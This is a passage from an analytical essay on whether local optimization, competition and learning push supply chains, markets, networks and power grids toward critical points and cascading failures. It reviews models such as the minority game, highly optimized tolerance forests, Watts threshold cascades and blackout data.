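Alternative suppliers change the result more than larger stocks do. A firm's production can stop in more ways as it depends on more essential inputs, and alternative sources of those inputs reduce that number. The fragile regime disappears from the model if firms have enough alternatives and can switch before a crisis has unfolded. Where switching is easy, trimming stocks therefore makes output somewhat less steady but does not lead to a critical point, and premise 3 fails. Yet alternatives are a kind of buffer and can erode too. *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* gives the example of a firm that accepts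 an exclusive contract with one supplier in return for better terms.

Large stocks can also make the system unstable, because they amplify changes in demand. A firm that raises its production target by one unit orders κ + 1 times the inputs for that unit, since it also enlarges its stock. With the settings of the main simulations, the steady state becomes unstable when κ exceeds about 12, even without productivity shocks.

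Martin and colleagues cite Lafrogne-Joussier and others, who studied French firms during the pandemic's supply disruptions and found that those with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output than the rest. This is some evidence that buffers protect the firms that hold them, which supports the model's mechanics. But that protection also gives firms a reason to keep buffers, which counts somewhat against premise 1.

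Like the delay model, this model does not simulate the drift toward the boundary. Martin and colleagues do not explicitly model the cost of inventories, and only argue that it would drive firms close to the boundary. They also leave out prices. In a real shortage, rising prices would reward firms that had kept stock, which might lead firms to stop trimming inventories before they reach the boundary.

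### Competition and the price of efficiency

Bouchaud concludes from such models that efficiency and resilience may be incompatible. Competition is a stronger reason to think so than complacency, because even an agent that understands the risk can lose out to its competitors.

Market makers are an example. They stand ready to buy and sell at any moment and earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. The spread also has to cover their losses, because a few trades come just before an extreme price move and wipe out the profit from many others. A market maker with a wider spread would be safer but would lose customers to a cheaper rival, so competition narrows spreads to about the level at which market makers break even. When prices become more volatile, they have no margin to absorb the extra losses, so they widen their spreads or offer to trade less. This reduces liquidity,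 which makes prices even more volatile.

This supports premise 1 well, since no market maker can keep a large buffer alone. It supports premise 3 less well, because breaking even does not by itself show how disturbances spread, which is what defines a critical point. Bouchaud notes that it would still be worth having a simple model that connects breaking even to criticality and can be used to calculate the sizes of the resulting price jumps.

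Bouchaud also describes pressures toward instability that don't depend on trimming. In one family of models, adding firms to a supply network without raising average productivity can only make it less stable. Products that require a wider range of inputs can also make it less stable, as can higher profit targets, which leave less of each firm's revenue to pay for inputs. All three pressures would destabilize the network unless productivity increased fast enough to compensate.

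"Incompatible" is still too strong as a general rule. Quick access to alternative suppliers has a cost, but the inventory model gives no reason to think it must always be prohibitive.

### Competitive entry

In financial markets, newcomers seeking profit could move the system toward its critical point. The minority game, the subject of a book by Challet, Marsili and Zhang, is a simplified model of a market in which each trader buys or sells in every round, and those on the less crowded side win. Selling is profitable when most others are buying, because their demand raises the price. Each trader has several rules for choosing based on the game's recent history, and uses whichever has worked best so far.

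Profits attract new traders, whose entry then removes the profits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after two price rises in a row, 60 traders habitually buy and 41 sell. A newcomer who sells in that situation wins every time. So does the next, but each one adds to the selling side. After 19 newcomers the sides are equal, and two price rises no longer help anyone predict the winning side.

With many traders and many possible histories, the game has a phase transition. Bouchaud explains that opportunities shrink as the number of traders increases and vanish at a critical number. Profits draw traders in when there are fewer than this, but when there are more, the average trader loses money after transaction costs and some leave. The number of traders therefore returns to the critical value without anyone aiming for it.

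In this model, the dynamics themselves push the system toward the critical point, which premise 3 requires and which doesn't happen in the buffer models. Something similar happens in an epidemic, where people grow cautious when cases rise and careless when they fall, keeping R near 1.

The critical point in this game, however, is where past prices stop being useful for prediction. The game contains no chain of failures in which one trader's loss causes the next. Bouchaud makes the further claim that an unpredictable market is also fragile, based on an analogy with balancing a stick.

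The weakest assumption is that traders keep entering until the last profit is gone. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to collect any. Traders have to cover the cost of data, research and capital, so they should stop entering while some predictable profit remains, before they reach the critical number. How many enter depends on those costs, so AI agents that could search for patterns almost for free would bring the market closer to its critical point. This reason for premise 4 does not depend on speed or similarity.

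### Removal of predictable signals

Balancing a stick on a fingertip is an example of control that undermines itself. A small tilt grows at some rate G, and the hand has to move to cancel that growth. Because G can change, the person has to keep estimating it by comparing the change in the tilt with the tilt itself.

Suppose G is 0.5 per step and random disturbances, such as gusts of air, add or subtract up to 0.1 degrees. From a tilt of 1 degree, the uncorrected stick moves by 0.4 to 0.6 degrees, which gives an estimate of G between 0.4 and 0.6. From a tilt of 0.1 degrees, it moves by −0.05 to 0.15 degrees, which gives an estimate between −0.5 and 1.5. G is therefore harder to estimate when the stick is steadier. Eventually a bad estimate leads to a wrong correction and a large swing, which makes G easy to estimate again.

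*Instability and Information*, a doctoral dissertation (Patzelt, 2014), describes how people balancing virtual sticks repeatedly produce deviations far larger than a Gaussian distribution would predict. After training, people behaved in qualitatively different ways on the same task, depending on how the experiment rewarded them. The instability therefore depends on the objective as well as the physics of the stick.

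Patzelt and Pawelzik (2018) apply this idea to trading in *Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets*. In a typical run of their model, 1,024 speculators hold money and stock. In each round, they all receive the same information, which is one of 512 possible states. Each speculator has a fixed, random table that tells it whether to buy or sell in each state. It offers 80% of its money when buying and 80% of its stock when selling. The price is the total money on offer divided by the total stock on offer.

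No speculator changes its table, but wealth moves between speculators. A speculator whose table happens to prescribe buying when the price is low and selling when it is high grows richer and places larger orders. Those orders raise the low prices and lower the high ones, so the predictable differences between states shrink. Patzelt and Pawelzik prove that, when there are many speculators and each trades a small share of its wealth, this process works much like gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, and minimizes the size of predictable price changes.

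The outcome depends on where the information comes from. In runs with external information, each state was a random draw unrelated to prices. Price changes shrank to a narrow band with a Gaussian distribution, in which extreme moves are practically absent. In runs with internal information, the state recorded whether each of the last nine price moves was up or down. The average price change also shrank, but the largest changes shrank much less. They formed a power-law tail that closely matched daily changes in the Dow Jones index since 1900, and they clustered as they do in the index.

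Internal information destabilizes the market because each price move helps determine the next state. Once the traders' wealth is balanced for recent patterns, the direction of the next move depends mostly on noise. An unexpected move can produce a pattern that has not occurred for a long time. Wealth is no longer balanced for that pattern, so the price jumps. Patzelt and Pawelzik found that the longer a state had been absent, the larger the price change when it returned. They also found that the more trading reduced the average price change, the heavier the tail of the distribution of price changes became.

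Internal and external information differ less sharply than this contrast suggests. When Patzelt and Pawelzik made some external states much rarer than others, the rare states again tended to bring large price changes when they recurred. Internal information differs in that the market generates the rare states itself. The heavy tail remained in a run that combined six internal signals with three external ones.

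Large fluctuations arise differently in the minority game, where too many traders with similar rules disrupt one another's coordination and average fluctuations increase. In Patzelt and Pawelzik's market, coordination succeeds and average fluctuations decrease, but better optimization causes large fluctuations rather than preventing them. The market repeatedly approaches a balance at which it is extremely sensitive to noise and is then thrown out of it, much like a pile that sweeps through its critical point, although the model has no branching ratio.

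The model's weakest assumption is that traders respond mainly to past prices. Real traders also read company accounts and the news, and they can abandon a rule that stops working. Patzelt and Pawelzik therefore expect the effect to be strongest in highly speculative markets. AI agents that trade mostly on one another's price moves would fit the model better than investors who study businesses. Patzelt and Pawelzik write that to confirm the theory, researchers would have to identify the information states that cause large price changes in a particular market.

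Patzelt's dissertation offers some support from an experiment with people, a "seesaw game" for groups in which removing predictable short-term price changes led to bubbles. The game was a deliberately simple version of the theory, so it shows that people can produce the effect under favourable conditions but doesn't measure how often markets do.

### From "can" to "does"

In the models, local optimization can bring a system to a critical point or to a similar kind of instability. It is much less certain that this happens in practice, partly because no single model includes every step of the argument. The delay and inventory models include buffers, cascades and serious harm, but the drift toward instability is only described in words and doesn't follow from the models' rules. In the minority game and Patzelt and Pawelzik's market, the drift does follow from the rules, but the agents are extremely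 simple and failures don't spread between them.

Bouchaud makes a similar criticism of the 1993 model by Bak, Chen, Scheinkman and Woodford. He writes that its production rules were chosen to make the system critical, so it remains unclear how supply chains in general would organize themselves into that state. The newer models have a critical point under less artificial rules, but they still do not derive the path to it from firms' decisions about their own stocks.

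The facts these models explain have other explanations. Large economies may fluctuate because a few giant firms produce so much of their output that shocks to those firms do not cancel out, as the economist Xavier Gabaix has argued. Alternatively, firms may overreact to shortages and surpluses. In a model by Théo Dessertaine and others, such overreaction can keep an economy in endless cycles or chaos without a critical point nearby. Large fluctuations are therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

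Bouchaud accepts most of this. The 2024 review says that researchers have proposed several mechanisms for financial markets, but that none has won acceptance through clear, falsifiable predictions. In 2026 Bouchaud concedes that there is "no smoking gun", but puts the burden of proof on economists who assume that large economies settle into a stable equilibrium. His challenge to their assumption is fair, but it isn't evidence that economies are at a critical point.

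Estimates of how much earlier market activity triggers later activity come closest to direct evidence, but they measure only how near a market is to criticality, not what brought it there. To test the drift itself, researchers would have to track buffers through a long calm period. If the erosion argument is right, stocks or time margins should shrink while disruptions are rare, and output should become more volatile as these buffers shrink, even though outside shocks grow no larger. If firms instead stop trimming their buffers while volatility is still low, premise 3 is wrong for that system.

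## Optimization that ends somewhere other than a critical point

Premise 3 can be wrong even if agents never stop optimizing. The models of buffer erosion represent a buffer as a single number, such as the minutes of slack in a timetable, and are used to find how low it can go. Agents that can also choose where to put their buffers may take a system far past its ordinary critical point while keeping large cascades rare. Other agents never settle into a steady state, or settle into one of several such states and occasionally jump to another.

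### A forest with one planner

Physicists often study cascades in a model forest, a square grid in which every cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If that cell holds a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has burned every tree connected to the first. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards, averaged over many sparks.

If the trees stand in random cells, denser planting raises the yield only up to the critical point, where about 59% of the cells hold trees. Above that density, one connected cluster of trees spans the grid, and the yield falls because a single spark can burn much of the forest.

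In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle replaced chance with a planner who knows how likely a spark is in each cell. In their example, sparks fall mostly near one corner of a grid 32 cells wide. The planner starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. The yield keeps rising past the critical density, to a peak above 0.9, because the planner leaves lines of empty cells as firebreaks. In this state, called highly optimized tolerance (HOT), the forest is robust to the disturbances the planner expected and fragile to others.

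In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) show why fire sizes in such a forest can follow a power law even though the forest is not critical. Smaller patches of trees limit the damage from each fire but require more land for firebreaks. The best patch size is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local probability of a spark, so patches should be four times larger where sparks are eight times rarer. For a bell-shaped pattern of sparks, the frequency of fires of size s falls as s^(−5/2). According to Marković and Gros, large events in SOC are small fluctuations amplified by chance, whereas in HOT they result from a design that accepts rare large losses to keep the frequent ones small.

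The table compares the planned forest with a self-organized critical one, in which trees sprout at random and lightning burns them down.

| Feature | SOC forest | HOT forest |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Irregular clusters of all sizes, similar everywhere | Compact patches, with most firebreaks where sparks are common |
| Density | Relatively low, at the critical point | Well above the critical point |
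| Yield | Relatively low | High, above 0.9 in the example |
| Effect of a design error | Hardly any | One misplaced tree in a firebreak lets fire into the next patch |
| Effect of a new pattern of sparks | Hardly any | Large fires can become more common than small ones |

The empty cells are the forest's buffer. At peak yield, fewer than 10% of the cells in the planned forest are empty, compared with about 41% in a random forest at its critical point. The planned forest still has smaller fires on average because its empty cells are placed where they stop fire from spreading. The average buffer is therefore a poor control parameter for any system whose buffers are deliberately placed. If it fell below the critical value for a random system, an analyst could not conclude that large cascades were near.

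However, one remark by Carlson and Doyle supports premise 3. If the planner can choose only the density, yield is highest at the critical point, and they suggest that primitive systems might become critical through this kind of simple optimization. An AI agent that applied one safety margin to everything it managed would resemble that planner. The five-premise argument may therefore fit crude optimizers better than sophisticated ones, whose systems would be more likely to suffer rare failures that nobody had designed for.

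### A forest with many owners

No one plans the whole Internet or a whole market, so *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides the forest among self-interested owners. The grid has 16,384 cells in equal square plots, and the number of owners ranges from one, which is the HOT case, to one per cell. Each owner decides which of their own cells to plant and earns the expected number of surviving trees minus a fixed cost per tree planted.

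The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no owner can gain by changing only their own planting. They started with an empty grid and let the owners repeatedly choose the best layout they could find, given what everyone else had planted.

A one-dimensional version shows the effect of self-interest simply. Suppose 10,000 cells form a line, lightning is equally likely to strike anywhere, and planting a tree costs half of what the tree is worth. By the formulas of Vorobeychik and colleagues, a single planner would leave a gap after about every 70 trees. If each cell has its own owner and all unbroken rows of trees are equally long, each row has between about 2,500 and 5,000 trees. Owners keep planting as long as the expected value of their own tree exceeds its cost, and they ignore the risk it adds to the other trees in the row. Together, they earn between nothing and about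 half of what the planner would.

On the two-dimensional grid, the yield depends on how many owners divide the forest. When planting was free, the yield fell only slightly up to about 256 owners, unless lightning was very concentrated in one corner. Beyond that, it dropped steeply and was close to zero with 4,096 owners. With one owner per cell, at most one cell stays empty, so almost any strike burns the whole forest. Planting costs made the decline milder.

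Density fell as the number of owners rose to 1,024, which surprised the researchers because owners ignore the harm their trees do to others. It fell because owners surrounded their plots with firebreaks against fires from next door, and some neighbours ended up building shared ones. With 4,096 owners, each plot was only two cells wide, too small for a firebreak to be worthwhile except where lightning was very likely, and density rose above the planner's level.

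With as few as 16 owners, the firebreaks were spread almost evenly over the grid and had little to do with where lightning usually struck. This made the forest less fragile. When the centre of the lightning moved to random places, forests with 16 to 1,024 owners lost less of their value than the planned forest did. But large fires became larger as the number of owners grew. The distribution of fire sizes was close to a power law with one owner or a few, but clearly curved with many.

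The even spread of firebreaks, the tolerance of new lightning patterns and the larger fires all resemble SOC. The high yield and density with up to a few hundred owners resemble HOT. But the forest does not approach a critical state, because fire sizes move away from a power law as the number of owners grows. With moderate numbers of owners, private firebreaks limit fires and premise 3 fails. With one owner per cell and free planting, self-interest results in a forest that stays far past the critical point, which is worse than SOC.

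The owners in the model know the exact probability of lightning in every cell and can see what everyone else has planted. Agents in a real market or server pool know much less about one another, so their private protection would probably work less well. The model's owners also never have to replant after a fire, so the model does not show whether experience of fires would make them more careful.

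### Giving up yield to avoid the largest losses

The HOT planner maximizes only the average yield. Newman and colleagues made the planner averse to large losses by using the utility function u = (1 − s)^α / α, where s is the share of the forest that burns. At α = 1 the planner still maximizes the average yield, and lower values of α give large fires more weight. At α = −3, for example, losing 90% of the forest is about 140 times as bad as losing half of it.

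Such a planner makes the largest patches smaller. Fire sizes then follow the power law only up to a certain size, and for any α below 0 the probability of a fire that burns everything falls to zero. On a grid 128 cells wide, this protection reduced the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900 at α = −3 and to 0.888 at α = −5. Newman and colleagues also expect smaller patches to limit the damage from design errors and unfamiliar patterns of sparks, but they did not test this.

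Bouchaud cites Carlson and Doyle's work to support the view that efficiency and resilience may be incompatible. They are nearly compatible in this forest, where giving up less than 2% of the yield eliminates the worst losses. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction in yield could be larger elsewhere. Their planner also owns the whole forest. Risk-averse owners of small plots would consider only their own trees, so their caution might not protect everyone else.

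### Learning agents that never settle

The forest models solve for an equilibrium, but agents that learn from experience may never reach one. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated two players with 50 possible moves each and fixed payoffs chosen at random. The players learned by repeating three steps many times.

1. Reduce the score of every move by a fraction α, which represents memory loss.
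2. Add the payoff that the move would have earned against the other player's current strategy.
3. Choose each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), where a higher β means a stronger preference for moves with high scores.

When the players forgot quickly and one's gain was largely the other's loss, they settled on fixed strategies. When they had long memories and their payoffs were less opposed, their strategies often cycled or became chaotic. A move could go almost unused for a long time and then suddenly become popular. Long memory has this effect because scores accumulate to large values when α is small, which makes the players react strongly to small differences in payoffs.

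In the chaotic games, total payoffs alternated between calm periods and bursts of large changes, much like prices in financial markets. But the distribution of these changes had exponential tails, so extreme changes were far rarer than under a power law. The players generated these changes themselves, without outside shocks or chains of failures.

More players make chaos more likely. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) calculated that k players with many possible moves and unrelated payoffs settle into a single equilibrium only if α/β is greater than √(e × (k − 1)), where e is about 2.718. This threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.5 for 101. According to Galla and Farmer, experiments with people suggest a typical α/β of about 0.03, which would often mean chaos. But people in those experiments chose among only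 a few moves, so the figure may not apply to complicated games.

The calculation also assumes that each player's payoff depends on what all the others do. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) placed learning agents in networks where each interacts only with its neighbours. They proved that the agents settle if they try apparently inferior moves often enough. The frequency that guarantees this depends on the number of neighbours, not directly on the total number of agents. In their simulations, 200 sparsely connected agents settled, whereas Sanders and colleagues had found that as few as five fully connected players could fail to settle. For premise 4, as for the branching ratio, the density of connections therefore matters more than the number of agents.

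Small groups of agents can still fail to settle. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), three agents competing for positions along a line kept oscillating. They did so under two different learning methods, so the oscillation was not specific to one algorithm.

### Several stable states

Sanders and colleagues found many possible equilibria instead of chaos when the players' interests were aligned. Bouchaud illustrates the danger of multiple equilibria with a restaurant whose customers prefer a full room. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nearly everyone would pay at most about €20 for a meal if the restaurant were empty and €50 if it were full. At any price between €20 and €50, the restaurant can stay either full or empty, depending on which it was to begin with.

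An owner who maximizes revenue will raise the price almost to €50. If the price goes slightly higher, some customers leave, which makes the restaurant less attractive to the others, and they leave too until it is empty. Lowering the price to €45 does not bring them back, because an empty restaurant fills up again only below about €20. Optimization has taken the system to the edge of a collapse, but not to a critical point with cascades of every size, and Bouchaud writes that the collapse in this example has no precursors.

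A system can also switch between stable states when conditions haven't changed. In a model by Bouchaud and the economist Roger Farmer, people try to predict an event whose probability depends on their own average belief. Their beliefs seem to settle but occasionally reverse. The frequency of reversals is roughly proportional to λ × e^(−A/λ), where λ is the rate at which people discount the past and A is a constant. If A/λ is 5, halving λ makes reversals about 300 times rarer, so a twofold error in λ could make an estimate of the risk wrong by a factor of hundreds.

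Feedback can also bring a system to the point where two states are equally stable. *Self-Organized Bistability Associated with First-Order Phase Transitions* (Muñoz, 2016) proposed this as a counterpart to SOC for abrupt transitions. Such a system has many small avalanches and a separate group of enormous ones that recur fairly regularly. According to *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition* (2020), avalanches in experiments with real sandpiles look remarkably similar to these.

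### How to tell the outcomes apart, and why it matters

The slope of a power law does not distinguish HOT from SOC. Manning, Carlson and Doyle show in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that when firebreaks are scarce, the frequency of fires of at least size s falls as s^(−1/2) in two dimensions, the same exponent as for the critical branching process. Carlson and Doyle propose a better test, which is to make small changes to the system's arrangement or surroundings. If its behaviour changes radically, it is probably in a HOT state.

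The result of this test affects where to add protection. In a HOT system, a few extra barriers in neglected places can prevent the worst losses with little downside, and trials with unfamiliar disturbances can reveal those places. A self-organized critical system has no such places, and extra buffers would disappear unless the incentives that eroded the earlier ones also changed.

Researchers could test for chaos by removing all outside disturbances. A sandpile comes to rest when no more grains fall, but chaotic learning agents keep fluctuating. This test is easy to run in a simulation of AI agents but impossible in a live market. Bursts of volatility are not enough to identify SOC, because they also occur in chaotic games. If chaos causes the bursts, guarding against triggers won't help, because there are none. Weaker reactions to recent payoffs, more exploration or fewer connections would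 be more likely to help.

A system with multiple stable states shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. Researchers can look for hysteresis by slowly worsening conditions until the system collapses and then reversing the change. A two-peaked distribution of cascade sizes is weaker evidence of multiple stable states, because a pile that sweeps through its critical point also produces small cascades and a separate group of landslides. After a landslide, however, the pile begins to rebuild under the same conditions as before. A system with hysteresis stays collapsed until conditions become much better than they were just before the collapse, so a rescue that only restores those earlier conditions will fail.

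The effect of a remedy also depends on how many agents share the system. Vorobeychik and colleagues tried fining owners for each tree they planted. With one owner per cell, a small fine raised the total yield considerably, but larger fines added little. With 64 owners or fewer, fines did not raise the yield and sometimes reduced it, because those owners already had good reasons to build firebreaks.

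## Cascades in networks, power grids and cloud computing

In the model forests, fire always spreads from a burning tree to its neighbours, but agents often survive a neighbour's failure. Premise 2 holds that when agents cut their buffers, each failure directly causes more failures elsewhere. Whether this happens depends on how failures reach an agent. The agent may react to the share of its neighbours that have failed, take over the load they were carrying, or lose something it cannot replace.

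### Failures that spread by thresholds

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts gave every agent a threshold, the share of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too. Watts meant the model to cover fads and innovations as well as breakdowns, so "failing" can also mean adopting a new product.

Suppose the threshold is 0.18. An agent with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. An agent with six neighbours survives one failure, which is 17%, but fails after two, and an agent with twelve fails after three. Watts calls an agent vulnerable if the failure of a single neighbour is enough to make it fail, so at this threshold the vulnerable agents are those with five neighbours or fewer. A cascade that starts with one agent can at first spread only through vulnerable agents.

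Let p_k be the share of agents with k neighbours and z the average number of neighbours. A random link leads to an agent with k neighbours with probability k × p_k / z. If k is 5 or less, that agent fails and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. The branching ratio R is therefore the sum of k(k − 1) × p_k / z for k from 1 to 5. In a random network, this equals z times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is 3 or less.

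| Average number of neighbours | Branching ratio R | Can one failure spread through a very large network? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | no |
| 2 | 1.71 | yes |
| 3 | 1.94 | yes |
| 5 | 1.33 | yes |
| 6 | 0.91 | no |
| 8 | 0.34 | no |

R exceeds 1 only if agents have between about 1.02 and 5.76 neighbours on average. Below this range, the network is split into small fragments, so a cascade runs out of agents to reach. Above it, too few agents are vulnerable for a cascade to spread. Watts's simulations with 10,000 agents gave nearly the same range.

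Cascade sizes are distributed very differently at the two edges of the range. At the lower edge, they follow the power law S^(−3/2) of the critical branching process. Near the upper edge, Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 neighbours. One cascade reached the whole network and the others stayed small. Agents with many neighbours can withstand one failure but not several, so once enough vulnerable agents have failed, the rest fail too. This cannot happen in a branching process.

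An average of 6.14 is also above the theoretical limit of 5.76. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) explains that cascades in finite networks can jump between separate clusters of vulnerable agents. A system slightly outside the dangerous range can therefore still collapse, and a long record of small incidents would not indicate that risk.

A lower threshold means a thinner buffer. With an average of eight neighbours, R rises from 0.34 at a threshold of 0.18 to 0.80 at 0.16, 1.5 at 0.14 and 2.5 at 0.12. Premise 2 therefore holds strongly in this model.

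Watts's model gives less support to premise 4, which lists dense connections as a danger. In the delay model, more inputs always made delays worse, because a task has to wait for the last input to arrive. Watts's agents become safer once they have more than a few neighbours, because each failed neighbour is then a smaller share of the total. An AI agent that takes a majority vote among its sources resembles Watts's agents, but one that needs every source resembles a task in the delay model, such as a train that can't leave without its crew.

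This protection depends on having few agents with very low thresholds. Watts found that varied thresholds make large cascades possible over a wider range of conditions, because some easily tipped agents are also well connected. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) shows that if low thresholds are common enough, adding connections helps cascades spread instead of suppressing them. In the boundary case, thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent with k neighbours is then vulnerable with probability 1/k, and Watts's condition gives an R of about 1 − 1/z. R is 0.9 with ten neighbours and 0.99 with a hundred, so adding connections brings such a system closer to its critical point.

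### Load that moves when a part fails

When a server or power line fails, others must carry its load, and some of them may be far away. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), modelled a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, so α sets its spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too.

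Motter and Lai removed single nodes from networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few hubs had very many links. Removing a random node rarely did much damage. When every node had 20% spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even with 100% spare capacity, over a fifth of the network was lost. In networks where every node had exactly three links, 5% spare capacity was enough to prevent cascades.

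The evenness of the load therefore mattered more than the size of the buffer. Nodes in the western American power grid have fairly similar numbers of links but very uneven loads. In the model, losing one heavily loaded node cut off more than half of the grid, even with a 100% buffer. The model exaggerates the damage to a real grid because electricity does not follow shortest paths, but the mechanism is general. If many AI agents used one provider's model and all switched to the same alternative when it failed, they could overload the alternative.

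Like the planned forest, these networks withstand ordinary failures but are vulnerable to particular ones. An operator who reduced buffers and watched for problems might learn little from random breakdowns, because most of them hit lightly loaded nodes.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two such networks, A and B, in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network and its partner works. Failures in one network can therefore cause failures in the other, which can cause further failures in the first.

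1. Some nodes in A fail at random.
2. Other nodes in A lose their connection to the main cluster and fail as well.
3. The partners of all these nodes in B fail, which cuts off further nodes in B.
4. The partners of those nodes in A fail, and so on until no more nodes lose their connection.

In a single random network with an average of four links per node, the main cluster survives until 75% of the nodes have failed. Two interdependent networks of this kind collapse after only 39% of the nodes in one of them have failed, according to Buldyrev and colleagues' formula. Their collapse is sudden, with about 31% of the nodes still working just before all of them fail, whereas a single network's main cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this difference between gradual and abrupt breakdown as the main sign of interdependence.

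Hubs make a single network more robust to random failures, but they make paired networks less robust because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it.

The model has no buffers, so a node stops as soon as its partner does. A power station with backup controls would keep running for a while, so real systems should be sturdier. The danger in the model comes from dependence between systems rather than from trimming spare capacity. Two systems that each look far from collapse can be much closer to it when they depend on each other, and the collapse need not resemble the critical point of a branching process.

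### The best amount of interconnection

Links between networks can also protect against cascades. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) ran the sandpile model on two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links within its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other. A node toppled when it held as many grains as it had links, and sent one grain along each link.

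As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade with more than 1,000 topplings in a given network fell by about 70%, but it rose again at higher values of p. In an isolated network, each toppling causes one more on average, a branching ratio of 1. At p = 0.075, each toppling causes about 0.98 in its own network and 0.02 in the other, where the cascade usually dies out. With many more connections, load returns more easily and cascades from the other network cross over more often.

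The total is still 1, so the connections redistribute cascades but leave the combined system at its critical point. The largest cascades across both networks grew with p, mainly because new links added capacity, which filled up with load. When Brummitt and colleagues rewired existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades hardly grew.

Choosing the connections that are best for one network may therefore make the worst events for the whole system larger, a side effect that local optimization ignores. The best number of connections may also differ between the networks. When one had three internal links per node and the other had four, the first did best at a p of about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3. The network with more capacity also caused larger cascades in the other, and Brummitt and colleagues warn that this could lead to an arms race for capacity.

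They found a similar benefit on maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States, connected by eight lines. Doubling the number of lines reduced the largest cascades in one of the grids. But sandpile rules leave out the physics of electricity, so grid owners cannot use the result to decide how many lines to build.

### Power grids as a self-organized critical system

Power grids are the best-developed engineering case for self-organized criticality, because researchers have modelled how grids slowly change as well as how failures cascade through them. *Dynamics, Criticality and Self-organization in a Model for Blackouts* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2002) and *A Probabilistic Loading-dependent Model of Cascading Failure and Possible Implications for Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2003) describe two opposing slow processes. Growing demand brings power lines closer to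 their limits, and engineers respond to the resulting blackouts by strengthening the grid.

The fast process is a blackout, in which a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, and some of those exceed their limits and fail too. When demand is close to a critical level, blackout sizes in such a model have a power-law tail, and the risk of a very large blackout rises sharply. Blackouts are rare in a lightly loaded grid, so demand catches up with capacity until blackouts become frequent enough to prompt upgrades, which restore some margin.

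This feedback supplies the drift that the models of delays and inventories lacked. But in the grid model, rising demand uses up the buffer without anyone trimming it. The result also depends on engineers waiting for blackouts before they act. If they added capacity ahead of demand, the grid could stay well below its critical point, and premise 3 would fail.

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) is the main statement of the theory. In such models, small blackouts prompt grid upgrades, so suppressing small blackouts can make the largest ones more likely. Brummitt and colleagues also mention this worrying implication.

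Historical blackout data are consistent with the theory but do not settle whether it is correct. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found a power-law tail in their sizes and moderate correlations over long periods. The same analysis of data from a sandpile model gave results of the same form. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, used 19 years of data and found that the number of blackouts varied with the season. Contrary to earlier results, they also found that very long gaps between blackouts were more common than an exponential distribution predicts. They therefore questioned the sandpile as a model of blackouts. Their objection applies more strongly to the sandpile, where grains are added at random and at a steady rate, than to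 the grid model, which could be extended to include seasonal weather and demand.

### City sizes as a rival explanation

*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) gives a simpler explanation of the power law that needs no critical point. It attributes the wide variation in blackout sizes to the wide variation in city sizes.

In their model, every node is a city, and generation is spread over the whole network because this is cheapest. A large city therefore imports much of its power. When lines fail and the network splits into islands, the city loses the power that came from the nodes now cut off from it. If one city has nearly all the demand, the size of the blackout is

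λ × (share of nodes cut off) × (demand of the city),

where λ is the share of their emergency limit that lines may use in normal operation. At λ = 0.9, for example, a cascade that cuts off two of six nodes leaves the city without 30% of its power. The same line failures around a city ten times larger would cause a blackout ten times larger, so blackout sizes inherit the power law of city sizes.

Nesti and colleagues compared the sizes of American cities with the sizes of 1,341 blackouts from 2002 to 2018. The number of cities with a population above x falls as x^(−1.37), and the number of blackouts that affect more than x customers falls as x^(−1.31). The difference between the exponents is smaller than the uncertainty in each, which is about 0.08. They fitted the blackout exponent to the 448 largest blackouts, far more than Clauset and colleagues had.

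The blackout exponent is hard to reconcile with a critical branching process, in which the number of cascades larger than x falls only as x^(−0.5). In a system that sweeps through its critical point, the number falls as x^(−1), which is closer to the blackout exponent but still differs from it by nearly four times the uncertainty. Neither comparison is decisive, because size in the branching process is the number of failures, while blackout size is the number of customers affected, and one failed line may cut off a village or half a city.

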